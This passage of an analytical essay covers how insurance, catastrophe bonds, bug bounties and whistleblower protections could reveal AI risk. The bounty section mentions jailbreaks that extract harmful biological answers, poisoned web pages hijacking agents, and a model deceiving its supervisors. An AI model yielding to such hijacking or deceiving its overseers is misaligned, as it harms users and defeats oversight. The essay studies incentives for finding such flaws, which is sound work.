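The insurer has to charge more than $1 million, because it must be able to pay $100 million in a bad year. It adds a loading to cover its running costs, the capital it keeps in reserve and the risk that its estimate is wrong. If it reserves $50 million for this policy, and its shareholders want 8% a year for risking that money, the capital adds $4 million. Running costs might add $500,000, bringing the premium to $5.5 million.

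If new tests then lead the insurer to double its estimate to 2%, the expected loss rises to $2 million and the premium to $6.5 million. The premium goes up by only 18% when the estimated risk doubles, because most of the premium pays for capital that the insurer needed anyway.

The price rises much more if the loading grows with the expected loss, as it does for catastrophe bonds, which pass the risk of a disaster to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains that the buyer of this protection pays the expected loss plus a multiple of it. With a multiple of 4, $100 million of protection costs $5 million a year at a 1% risk and $10 million at 2%.

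A premium is therefore an imperfect guide to what an insurer believes. A premium of $6.5 million could come from a 2% estimate under the first method or a 1.3% estimate under the second. But an insurer that becomes slightly more worried can charge slightly more, while a tester has to decide whether a danger is likely enough to report.

Insurers can also set conditions. *The coverage gap* reports that QBE offers cover for fines under the EU's AI Act, but only to customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules. Conditions partly counter moral hazard, the problem that an insured company has less reason to prevent a loss because it expects compensation. When an insurer doesn't want a risk at any price it can charge, it can write an exclusion, a clause that removes a class of loss from the policy.

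### Losses above the limit

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that such a policy covers. If the accident does $300 million of damage, the expected damage and the insurer's expected claims are both $3 million a year. If it does $30 billion of damage, the expected damage rises to $300 million a year, but the insurer's expected claims stay at $3 million because it never pays more than the policy's limit.

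A safeguard that reduced the damage from $30 billion to $1 billion would save this insurer nothing. One that halved the chance of the accident would save the insurer $1.5 million a year and society $150 million. The insurer wouldn't spend $2 million on inspections to halve that chance, even though society would gain 75 times that amount.

The AI company is still liable for losses above the policy's limit. Cristian Trout, a researcher at the AI Underwriting Company, the start-up that also funds AVERI, calculates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment. Smaller developers might not survive one that size. The most commercial cover any company has is also about $20 billion. Some losses would be too large for anyone to pay. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of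 spare capital, while COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion.

Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover, and its own insurance didn't pay for all of it. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The warning is probably right, but companies selling shares have a legal reason to list every danger. Investors who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out, and they have weaker grounds if the prospectus included it. For warnings in a prospectus, *F*, the cost of a false alarm in the toy model, is therefore close to zero.

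Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours mandatory insurance, concedes in his AI Frontiers essay that extreme, very unlikely catastrophes would hardly affect the premium, but argues that the precautions against ordinary losses are largely the same ones that prevent the worst. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, exposed weak containment, which could also be the first stage of something much worse. His argument is persuasive for containment and computer security, but less so for biological weapons, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen may not cause any small insured losses first.

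### How insurers come to underprice

Competition can favour the insurer that underestimates risk the most. Suppose the true chance of a $100 million claim is 1% a year, and five insurers estimate it at 0.4%, 0.7%, 1%, 1.3% and 1.6%. Their average estimate is correct, but the customer buys from the cheapest. If each insurer charges one and a half times its expected loss, the winner collects $600,000 a year against average claims of $1 million a year. There is a 90% chance that no claim arrives in ten years, and during that time the winner appears to have priced the risk well while the other four have no customer.

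When many insurers are chasing market share, which the industry calls a soft market, they have less reason to insist on inspections that annoy customers. Trout expects insurers in a competitive AI market to make only some effort to price the risk in advance, and then to wait and see. An underwriter, the employee who decides whether to accept a customer and at what price, may think even less far ahead if bonuses depend on this year's premiums, because the bonus can arrive long before a claim does.

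A large company can avoid outside judgement of its risks by using a captive, an insurer that it owns. Google and Microsoft both have captives, as Trout notes in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). A captive can be a sensible way to manage money, but its parent appoints its managers and bears its losses, so it adds no independent opinion. If a law let developers meet an insurance requirement through captives, the largest developers would be judging their own risks.

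The prospect of government rescue weakens the incentive further. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments can't credibly promise never to help victims of a huge disaster or bail out a critical industry. Insurers and AI companies can both count on that help without paying for it. Insurance, even from a government, is no use against a catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

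### Reinsurers and brokers

Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, who worry about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer sells AI policies with a $5 million limit to 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of a full claim. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $50 million. If every customer relies on the same AI model and that model fails, the bill is $5 billion. CSIS thinks no insurer has yet credibly priced this risk. A reinsurer that covers several such insurers loses more than any one of them by ignoring it, so it has a strong reason to ask which models their customers use.

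Brokers arrange policies, usually for a commission, but unlike insurers they don't pay the claims. They gain when a customer is frightened enough to buy cover and when the insurer asks few awkward questions. In cyber insurance, which covers hacking and data breaches, brokers and clients have pressed insurers to keep their assessments light, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

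A broker has good reason to tell clients about gaps in a policy. The client may buy another policy to fill the gap, and may sue the broker if they discover it only after a loss. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a divided market in which policies that don't mention AI could lead to disputed claims. But a broker can give this bad news about the policy without knowing anything about how dangerous the client's AI systems are.

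### What an AI exclusion says about risk

Many American insurers use standard wording from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three optional ISO clauses on generative AI. Under the broadest, a general liability policy no longer covers injuries, property damage or harms such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. The other two are narrower, and one applies to claims over products and finished work. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals, and it applies to almost any use of AI.

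More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. It also cites a report in The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. An insurer with approval can exclude AI but doesn't have to. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the Verisk clauses, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force. No admitted (state-licensed) insurer offered a product to replace the lost cover. By November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

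An insurer may exclude AI because it is unsure how large the risk is, even if it doesn't think the risk is high. An insurer that puts the chance of a large claim at 1% might accept the risk, while one that thinks the chance is anywhere between 0.01% and 5% might refuse, even if its best guess is below 1%. This fits Lam's explanation to Insurance Journal that exclusions give underwriters enough stability to accept a customer they might otherwise turn away. An insurer may also exclude AI from its ordinary policy to sell the cover separately, or because American courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the customer's favour.

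An exclusion shows that the insurer won't cover the risk at the ordinary price, but it gives no probability. It usually treats a builder who uses a chatbot to write brochures the same as a company running thousands of unsupervised agents, and neither can get the cover back by being more careful. The insurer loses nothing if AI turns out to be dangerous, and at most some customers who wanted the cover if it turns out to be safe. In that respect an exclusion resembles OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out critical capabilities.

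Exclusions can still make companies more careful. A solvent company that has to pay for its own accidents has more reason to prevent them than one whose insurer pays and never inspects. Before 2000, insurers excluded losses caused by the Y2K date bug and pressed customers to fix their computers. CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, and they may, but slower adoption wouldn't necessarily make AI less safe.

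### Specialist insurers

A few companies, however, have concluded that AI risk can be priced. According to CSIS, the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Before offering cover, underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they govern AI. Such policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

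Fear of AI helps specialists sell insurance, but they lose money if AI then causes unexpected harm. The first incentive is visible in an often-quoted figure, a 978% rise in US lawsuits involving generative AI between 2021 and 2025. CSIS credits the data to Testudo, a start-up that sells AI liability insurance, and Insurance Journal credits a study by Gallagher, a broker. Both companies earn money when businesses are alarmed. The count may well be accurate, but a percentage rise from a very low base sounds more alarming than the number of cases would.

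Having to pay claims gives specialist insurers a reason to be accurate, but not necessarily to look closely at a customer's AI. Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that it can quote a price within an hour, based on broad facts such as which company supplies the customer's model. Testudo also scans court records to see where lawsuits are coming from. That may be a good way to predict lawsuits, but many dangers haven't led to any yet.

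The AI Underwriting Company supplies standards, audits and risk models to insurers. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues for this business. Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist founded the company. Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. These connections bring expertise that ordinary insurers lack, but they also mean that some people who want insurers to rely on AI evaluations have ties to an evaluator and a developer. A start-up that supplies the estimate also loses less from an error when another company pays the claims.

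### Proposals to make developers insure

Weil wants to require AI developers to carry liability insurance instead of hiring licensed verifiers. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. Weil says this would not require the government to judge which models are safe. Insurers would make that judgement, or hire evaluators to help them.

The history of product testing partly supports him. Fire insurers backed the laboratory now known as UL in 1894, when they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they want a certificate they can trust. A company that buys an AI agent may care much less about whether it attacks somebody else's computers.

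Developers would still choose and pay their insurers, so insurers that underestimate the danger would have an advantage. Weil partly addresses this by proposing that insurers publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. The published assessments could be as valuable as the insurance.

Trout would require only the few most advanced developers to buy cover, for named catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Captives would not count, and insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. He thinks a broad law that made thousands of companies buy $100 million of cover would achieve little, because insurers would spread their attention thinly and exclude catastrophes, and the biggest developers would use captives.

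Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such policies. Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at 6% to 10% of the limit per year, but he doesn't expect them to offer much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. By comparison, typical cyber premiums are 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

He therefore wants the AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to create a joint pool. Either body would probably be the only one selling this insurance, so developers couldn't shop for a lenient insurer. A mutual's members would also have a reason to watch each other. If six companies shared a $2 billion loss equally, each would pay about $333 million for one member's carelessness. But all six would suffer if the public learned of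 a serious problem at any of them, so they might discipline a careless member without telling the public.

Trout says he finished the research before joining the AI Underwriting Company, which did not fund it. His employer would still benefit if the law made developers buy insurance, since insurers would need someone to assess the developers. But the single mutual he prefers might do without the start-up's help, so that design isn't obviously the best one for his employer.

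### What cyber insurance did for security

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue's influential paper *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers can sometimes set and enforce safety standards better than governments. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied a decade later that most of what insurers do only offsets moral hazard. If insurance makes a company careless and the insurer's inspections make it careful again, nobody is safer than before the company was insured. Insurers also have less reason to invest in a customer's safety if a competitor can then offer the safer customer a lower price.

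*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance shows what would happen with AI insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in the hope that insurers would find the best security practices and offer discounts to customers who followed them. The paper reports that most insurers instead relied on questionnaires and set prices by a customer's revenue and industry. A company could truthfully report that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, while leaving some old accounts unprotected.

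Trout replies that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion, the industry paid out only 32.4% of its premiums in claims. He takes this as evidence that insurers had priced large attacks well. But he also says that paying out less than 40% suggests overpricing, so the figure is better evidence of cautious pricing than of accurate pricing.

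Profit also doesn't show that insurers can tell careful customers from careless ones. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of a large claim, and another five each have a 3% chance. An insurer that charges all ten as if the chance were 2% will collect enough to pay the claims, but a careless company that improved its security would save nothing on its premium. Trout accepts this weakness but points out that premiums based on size still rise as a company does more of a risky activity. That could slow a race between AI companies a little, even if it didn't make any of them more careful.

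The two sides also disagree about what caused the surge in ransomware, attacks in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums in response. Trout blames the pandemic, which almost nobody foresaw. Schwarcz and Wolff date the unexpected claims to 2019 and 2020, and if claims were already surging in 2019, the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues that ransom payments may have made matters worse by funding further attacks, which increased demand for insurance. Although an insurer wants its own customers to be safe, the industry would sell little of this insurance if the danger disappeared.

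After an attack, a cyber insurer may prefer not to have bad news in writing. Some insurers supply lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, in case the findings help someone prove negligence. Trout and his critics both describe this practice, which reduces the customer's legal risk but also makes it harder for the customer to prevent the next attack. American law can also discourage insurers from giving serious safety advice, because an insurer that gives bad advice may owe damages to the people who get hurt.

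Trout points to improvements since then. Some cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and insurers have largely agreed to require multi-factor authentication. In one way, AI is easier to assess than a new kind of reactor, because testers can attack a live model quite cheaply. He and his critics agree that companies should have to tell the government more about their safeguards and incidents. Without those reports, insurers will mostly see the accidents that companies couldn't hide.

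### The nuclear record

Trout's best example is nuclear power. Utilities wouldn't build plants without affordable insurance, so the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators clearly liable, required them to buy insurance and had the government take on larger losses. Insurers pooled their money in what became American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the only seller of some of the required insurance. ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those with a worse engineering rating. Its ratings tend to agree with reports by the government's nuclear regulator and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the plant operators set up. The operators' own mutual insurer uses the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. Those ratings are based partly on inspections by staff from other plants.

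The insurers also seem to have estimated the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, or once a year in a fleet of 400 reactors. A government-commissioned report from 1975 had estimated one in 20,000 reactor-years. Trout reports that a review of actual incidents in 1992 found the insurers' figure was closer.

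This comparison needs some caution, partly because insurers charge more than the loss they expect. If they charged five times that loss, a premium that seems to imply a risk of 1 in 400 would reflect an estimate of 1 in 2,000, which is still ten times the government's. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 also came between the government's report and the study of premiums. If the study used premiums set after the accident, the insurers had evidence that the government's experts had lacked.

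American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At a constant rate of 1 in 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers were too pessimistic. Trout says that critical safety incidents fell by more than a factor of ten and gives insurers a good share of the credit. But regulators also tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, and operators founded their institute the same year. It is hard to isolate the insurers' contribution because there was no similar group of uninsured plants for comparison.

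Even in this successful case, insurers cover only the first layer of a disaster's cost. Adjusted for inflation, ANI's maximum payout has hardly grown since 1957. Above that, every reactor operator owes a share of the cost of an accident at any plant. The government based the fees for its own indemnities on a plant's power output, which, as Trout points out, gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once they had built it.

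Nuclear power shows that insurers can inspect and price a rare danger when they employ engineers, the technology is stable and no rival offers an easier inspection. Abraham and Schwarcz also accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses. AI insurance in 2026 looks more like the early cyber market, where insurers competed, set low coverage limits and based prices on broad facts about the customer. Trout's mandate would bring it closer to the nuclear model, but a reactor can run for decades on much the same design, while an AI company may replace its best model within months.

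### Putting a price on larger disasters

Catastrophe bonds could extend cover beyond what insurers will sell. An AI company would pay investors a yearly sum, and the investors' money would sit in a separate fund. If a defined disaster happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose their money. Unlike an insurer, the fund can't go bankrupt before it pays. AI Frontiers estimates that if five companies each paid about $10 million a year, and the yearly price was 10% to 14% of the amount covered, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million of cover in total.

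That sum, shared among five companies, is little more than OpenAI's reported insurance, but the bonds would also produce a public price. Investors in catastrophe bonds have usually wanted three to six times the expected loss, so a price of 12% a year would suggest an expected loss of 2% to 4%. The true figure might be lower, because an AI disaster would probably hurt technology shares too, and investors would want a higher return for the risk of losing money on both at once.

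AI Frontiers suggests that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, it would be a sign that the danger was greater than developers assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't understand what would trigger a payout, so a failed sale would be as hard to interpret as an exclusion. The proposal relies on an independent safety index to set each company's payments. If the companies paid for that index, whoever produced it would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency.

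For disasters that no market can cover, Trout proposes a compulsory government scheme with a fee for each large training run. The government would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, most of them independent. Each expert would estimate the risk and predict how the others would answer. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would determine the experts' pay by rewarding answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If experts predicted that 20% of the group would put the chance of some disaster above 1%, and 30% did, that 30% would earn a reward.

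In theory, an expert who expects most of the others to be honest does best by being honest too, and the scheme can pay experts without waiting for a disaster. Developers have an obvious reason to give low estimates, so Trout suggests ignoring a company's own answer when calculating its fee. The company might then exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees, or collude with them to give low answers. He would fine companies for colluding and reward whistleblowers. Even if everyone answered honestly, they could all be wrong, since the scheme would pay experts for reporting what they believed, whether or not it was accurate.

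## People rewarded for each problem they find

Trout's survey would pay experts for what they believe about a danger, but a bounty hunter who believes a product has a flaw earns nothing until the company confirms it. Some whistleblowers earn a share of the money a government recovers because of their reports, short sellers profit when a company's shares fall, and journalists can build careers by exposing scandals. Few of these people need a product to launch on time. But somebody usually has to confirm their bad news before they gain from it, which is difficult when a danger hasn't harmed anyone yet.

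### What AI companies pay for

AI companies run security bounties for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data, and safety bounties for flaws in how a model behaves. Most of the bounty terms below come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded nine companies. Pogorelec (2026) reported OpenAI's newer security rewards in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Quinn, writing for the news site Digit, reported the top payment in OpenAI's safety scheme.

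| Scheme | Pays for | Highest payment | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety (private) | Jailbreaks that get harmful biological answers | $35,000 | Hunters sign a non-disclosure agreement and may reveal only that the scheme exists and that they took part |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 biology (April to June 2026) | A single jailbreak that works on all five test questions | $25,000, to the first person who manages it | A non-disclosure agreement covers prompts, answers and findings |
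| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's secrets, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | Not given in the launch announcement |
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws in products such as ChatGPT | $172,000 with bonuses | Responsible disclosure |
| Google, AI products | Abuse and security flaws, including "rogue actions" | $20,000 | The finder decides when to publish but should warn Google first |
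| Meta, AI products | Privacy and security flaws, such as extracting training data | $30,000 | Meta gets reasonable time to investigate first |
| xAI | Security flaws only, not model behaviour | About $20,000 | Confidential until xAI closes the report |

The institute found no public scheme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works across many topics. It raised the maximum to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and now offers up to $35,000. But OpenAI's top reward for security bugs is still about 23 times the top reward in its public safety scheme, so someone who could do either kind of work has a strong reason to look for software bugs.

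OpenAI originally excluded model safety from its bounties. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted its reason, that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI launched the safety scheme in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), but its rules still reflect much of the old reasoning. If an attacker's text can hijack somebody's agent, the attack must work at least half the time to earn a reward. A poisoned web page that hijacked only 10% of the 100,000 agents that read it would give the attacker control of 10,000, but the person who found the flaw wouldn't qualify. The rule has a practical purpose, because models behave partly at random and OpenAI can't fix a problem it can't reproduce. Anthropic likewise pays nothing for a security report that is too vague to reproduce.

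OpenAI may reward reports of other flaws case by case, if the flaws lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". These conditions still exclude many problems. A researcher might have good evidence that a model occasionally deceives its supervisors, or that a training method will probably produce a dangerous model in two years. Neither problem has a patch, and a company that disagreed with the researcher wouldn't have to pay.

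The company that receives the report also decides whether it is valid. It has some reason to be fair, since good hunters can work elsewhere. Non-disclosure agreements are a bigger worry, because a hunter who signs one can't warn the public if the company pays for a jailbreak and then doesn't fix it. Secrecy about a working biological jailbreak is sensible, but the agreement could still allow the hunter to tell a government testing institute.

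### When a report costs almost nothing

In the toy model, a reward for confirmed findings paid nothing for false alarms. This saves money, but someone still has to spend time reading the false reports. The best record of this problem comes from curl, a free program that a huge number of devices use to transfer data. In 2025, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, posted six years of results. Of 520 reports, 78 identified real security flaws and 104 identified ordinary bugs, so about two-thirds identified neither.

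Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by July only about 5% of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. About 20% were "AI slop", written by chatbots about problems that didn't exist. The project had to read about 20 reports to find one real vulnerability, up from about seven.

Suppose a chatbot can draft a report for $5 and a confirmed flaw earns $5,000. Sending the report is profitable on average if it has more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. Reporters also have a reason to exaggerate. Stenberg said in a talk covered by LWN, a Linux news site, that every report arrives labelled critical because reporters hope for a big payout. He tried making them declare their use of AI, and he tried banning and publicly shaming them, but the flood of reports continued. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026 because it had concluded that the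 bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith", according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, later said that almost every report now involved AI but junk was no longer a problem. The share of reports that were confirmed was back to about 15%, although Stenberg was receiving twice as many. Ending the payments presumably drove away people who were guessing, but AI tools had also improved, and dozens of other open-source projects noticed the same change.

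Google's experience suggests that money still matters. In October 2026 it suspended its paid bounty for open-source software because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Garland, 2026, *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). Google had been paying up to $31,337 for a serious flaw, while curl by then paid nothing.

OpenAI raised its security rewards three weeks later. It also began paying more for high-quality reports and introduced five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher tiers. A regular bug hunter with a good record has more to lose from a careless report than a newcomer does. OpenAI can also use its own models to reproduce flaws, whereas a volunteer project has to use its volunteers' time.

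### Who exposes corporate fraud

Many dangers are visible only to a company's staff, who risk much more than a bounty hunter if they speak. The best evidence on what persuades them to do so comes from financial fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, 7%.

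Anyone who reveals fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf under the False Claims Act and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These awards are much more likely in healthcare, because the government is a large customer there. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds in their sample and 14% of the others. The gap remained after they accounted for how heavily industries were regulated and how many layers of management they had. The awards are a plausible explanation, but the whole sample contains only 27 employee whistleblowers.

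Roughly two in five of the employees who spoke up hid their identity. Of those who didn't, 82% said their employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties. Three employees had collected awards averaging $46.7 million, but such cases could take up to ten years.

Dyck and colleagues also checked whether the awards encouraged baseless claims, and found that a smaller share of shareholder lawsuits were frivolous in healthcare than elsewhere. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since a baseless claim under the False Claims Act need not lead to a shareholder lawsuit. The US Justice Department joins only about a quarter of the suits that whistleblowers bring under the act, and most of the rest recover little.

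The SEC has an award programme, which Congress created in 2010. The agency pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when those penalties exceed $1 million. In the 2024 financial year it received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded $255 million to 47 people. These figures show that free submission can attract many useless tips, but they don't give an accuracy rate, because awards often follow tips from years earlier and a sound tip may lead to a penalty too small to qualify.

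The programme may be worthwhile even if it attracts many bad tips, as long as the agency can pick out the good ones. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee compared companies that the programme newly exposed to paid whistleblowing with companies whose staff could already earn awards under state laws. Accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% at the newly exposed companies relative to the others.

Courts may be better than the SEC at separating strong claims from weak ones, according to Casey and Niblett's model in *Noise Reduction*. Someone suing under the False Claims Act needs a lawyer, who often gets paid only if the case succeeds and therefore turns weak cases away. People can send the SEC a tip without persuading anyone first.

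Business groups think the awards are too generous. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) would cap them at $15 million. Employees who sue without first using their employer's reporting system would also be limited to 10% of the recovery. The paper calculates that the $15 million cap would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years. This assumes the same people would have come forward for less, which is possible because $15 million is still a lot of money.

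The second proposal might change less than its supporters expect. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, a 2010 interview study, found that 18 of 22 company insiders had tried to fix the problem internally before they sued. But all of them came from cases that settled, and people with weaker cases may behave differently.

All these awards are a share of recovered money. A near miss at an AI company may leave no money to recover, in which case the employee who reports it gets no award.

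### What the law offers AI staff

The main laws written for AI whistleblowers forbid retaliation but pay no awards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who tell the authorities that a developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions, according to the Future of Life Institute.

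California's protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. A catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An employee who doesn't know whether a danger is that large can't be sure they are protected.

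The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect AI staff nationwide who take a warning to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Anyone who suffered retaliation could win back their job and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Senators from both parties sponsor the bill, and 22 groups have written in support, according to Senator Grassley's office (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In June 2026, more than a year after its introduction, the bill was still in its first committee.

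The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive forbids retaliation against whistleblowers but doesn't require member states to pay them. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel and sets deadlines for replying to reports. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent.

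Such protection may not be enough. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, also protected corporate whistleblowers from retaliation. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect, although they had only about two years of cases to examine. Suppose an employee earning $500,000 a year loses two years' pay after giving a warning, and has a 40% chance of eventually winning double that pay in court. The loss is $1 million and the expected compensation is $800,000, so the employee is worse off even before legal bills, lost shares and the trouble of finding another job in a small industry.

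AI staff can already earn an award for reporting a danger if it involves fraud. The SEC might pay if a company misled investors about safety, and the False Claims Act might apply if the government bought a model because of false assurances. But if a company openly admits its model is dangerous and sells it anyway, neither programme offers much to an employee who objects.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

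In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than a year's salary. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later described colleagues as marginalised, refused to sign, though he thought this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

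Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it to. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and released most of them from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a "right to warn" about AI risks. In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also made staff give up their right to a government award.

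A clause like this silences people even if the company never enforces it. If someone with $2 million in shares thinks a single critical remark carries a 10% chance of losing them, the remark has an expected cost of $200,000.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses with former employees, except where both sides agree not to disparage each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict public statements, but not reports to managers or regulators. Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements in July 2024. Meta still enforces one against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

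The institute scored companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, many taken from international standards and the EU directive. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. xAI scored 1.0, and the other four companies 0.5 or less. A company gets no points where the institute has no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as a poor policy.

When asked which concerns its policy explicitly covers, OpenAI selected breaches of its safety framework and pressure to compromise on safety, but not misleading regulators or the public about what its AI can do. It also didn't select former employees as people the policy protects from retaliation. However, it was the only company credited with promising to acknowledge a report within seven days.

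None of the nine got any credit for watching for retaliation in the year after an investigation, or for publishing how many reports it receives and what happens to them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether staff trust these channels enough to use them.

### Aviation's waiver

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. That second airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the crew that crashed.

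The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. The regulator waives penalties only for unintentional violations that a pilot reports within ten days, and only if the pilot has had no other violation in the previous five years. It may still record the violation. The FTC could offer a similar waiver for AI incidents.

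NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports, but nobody has a good estimate of how many accidents they prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. There is better evidence that fear of punishment keeps people quiet. When Denmark introduced confidential reporting without penalties in 2001, reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year.

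Unlike any of the cash awards for whistleblowers, the waiver rewards reports of near misses. It could also protect individual AI staff, such as a tester who accidentally leaves a model connected to the internet. But it helps only people who might otherwise be penalized. An AI researcher who thinks the chief executive is about to release a dangerous model has broken no rule, so they gain nothing from a waiver.

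### Lawyers, short sellers, journalists and academics

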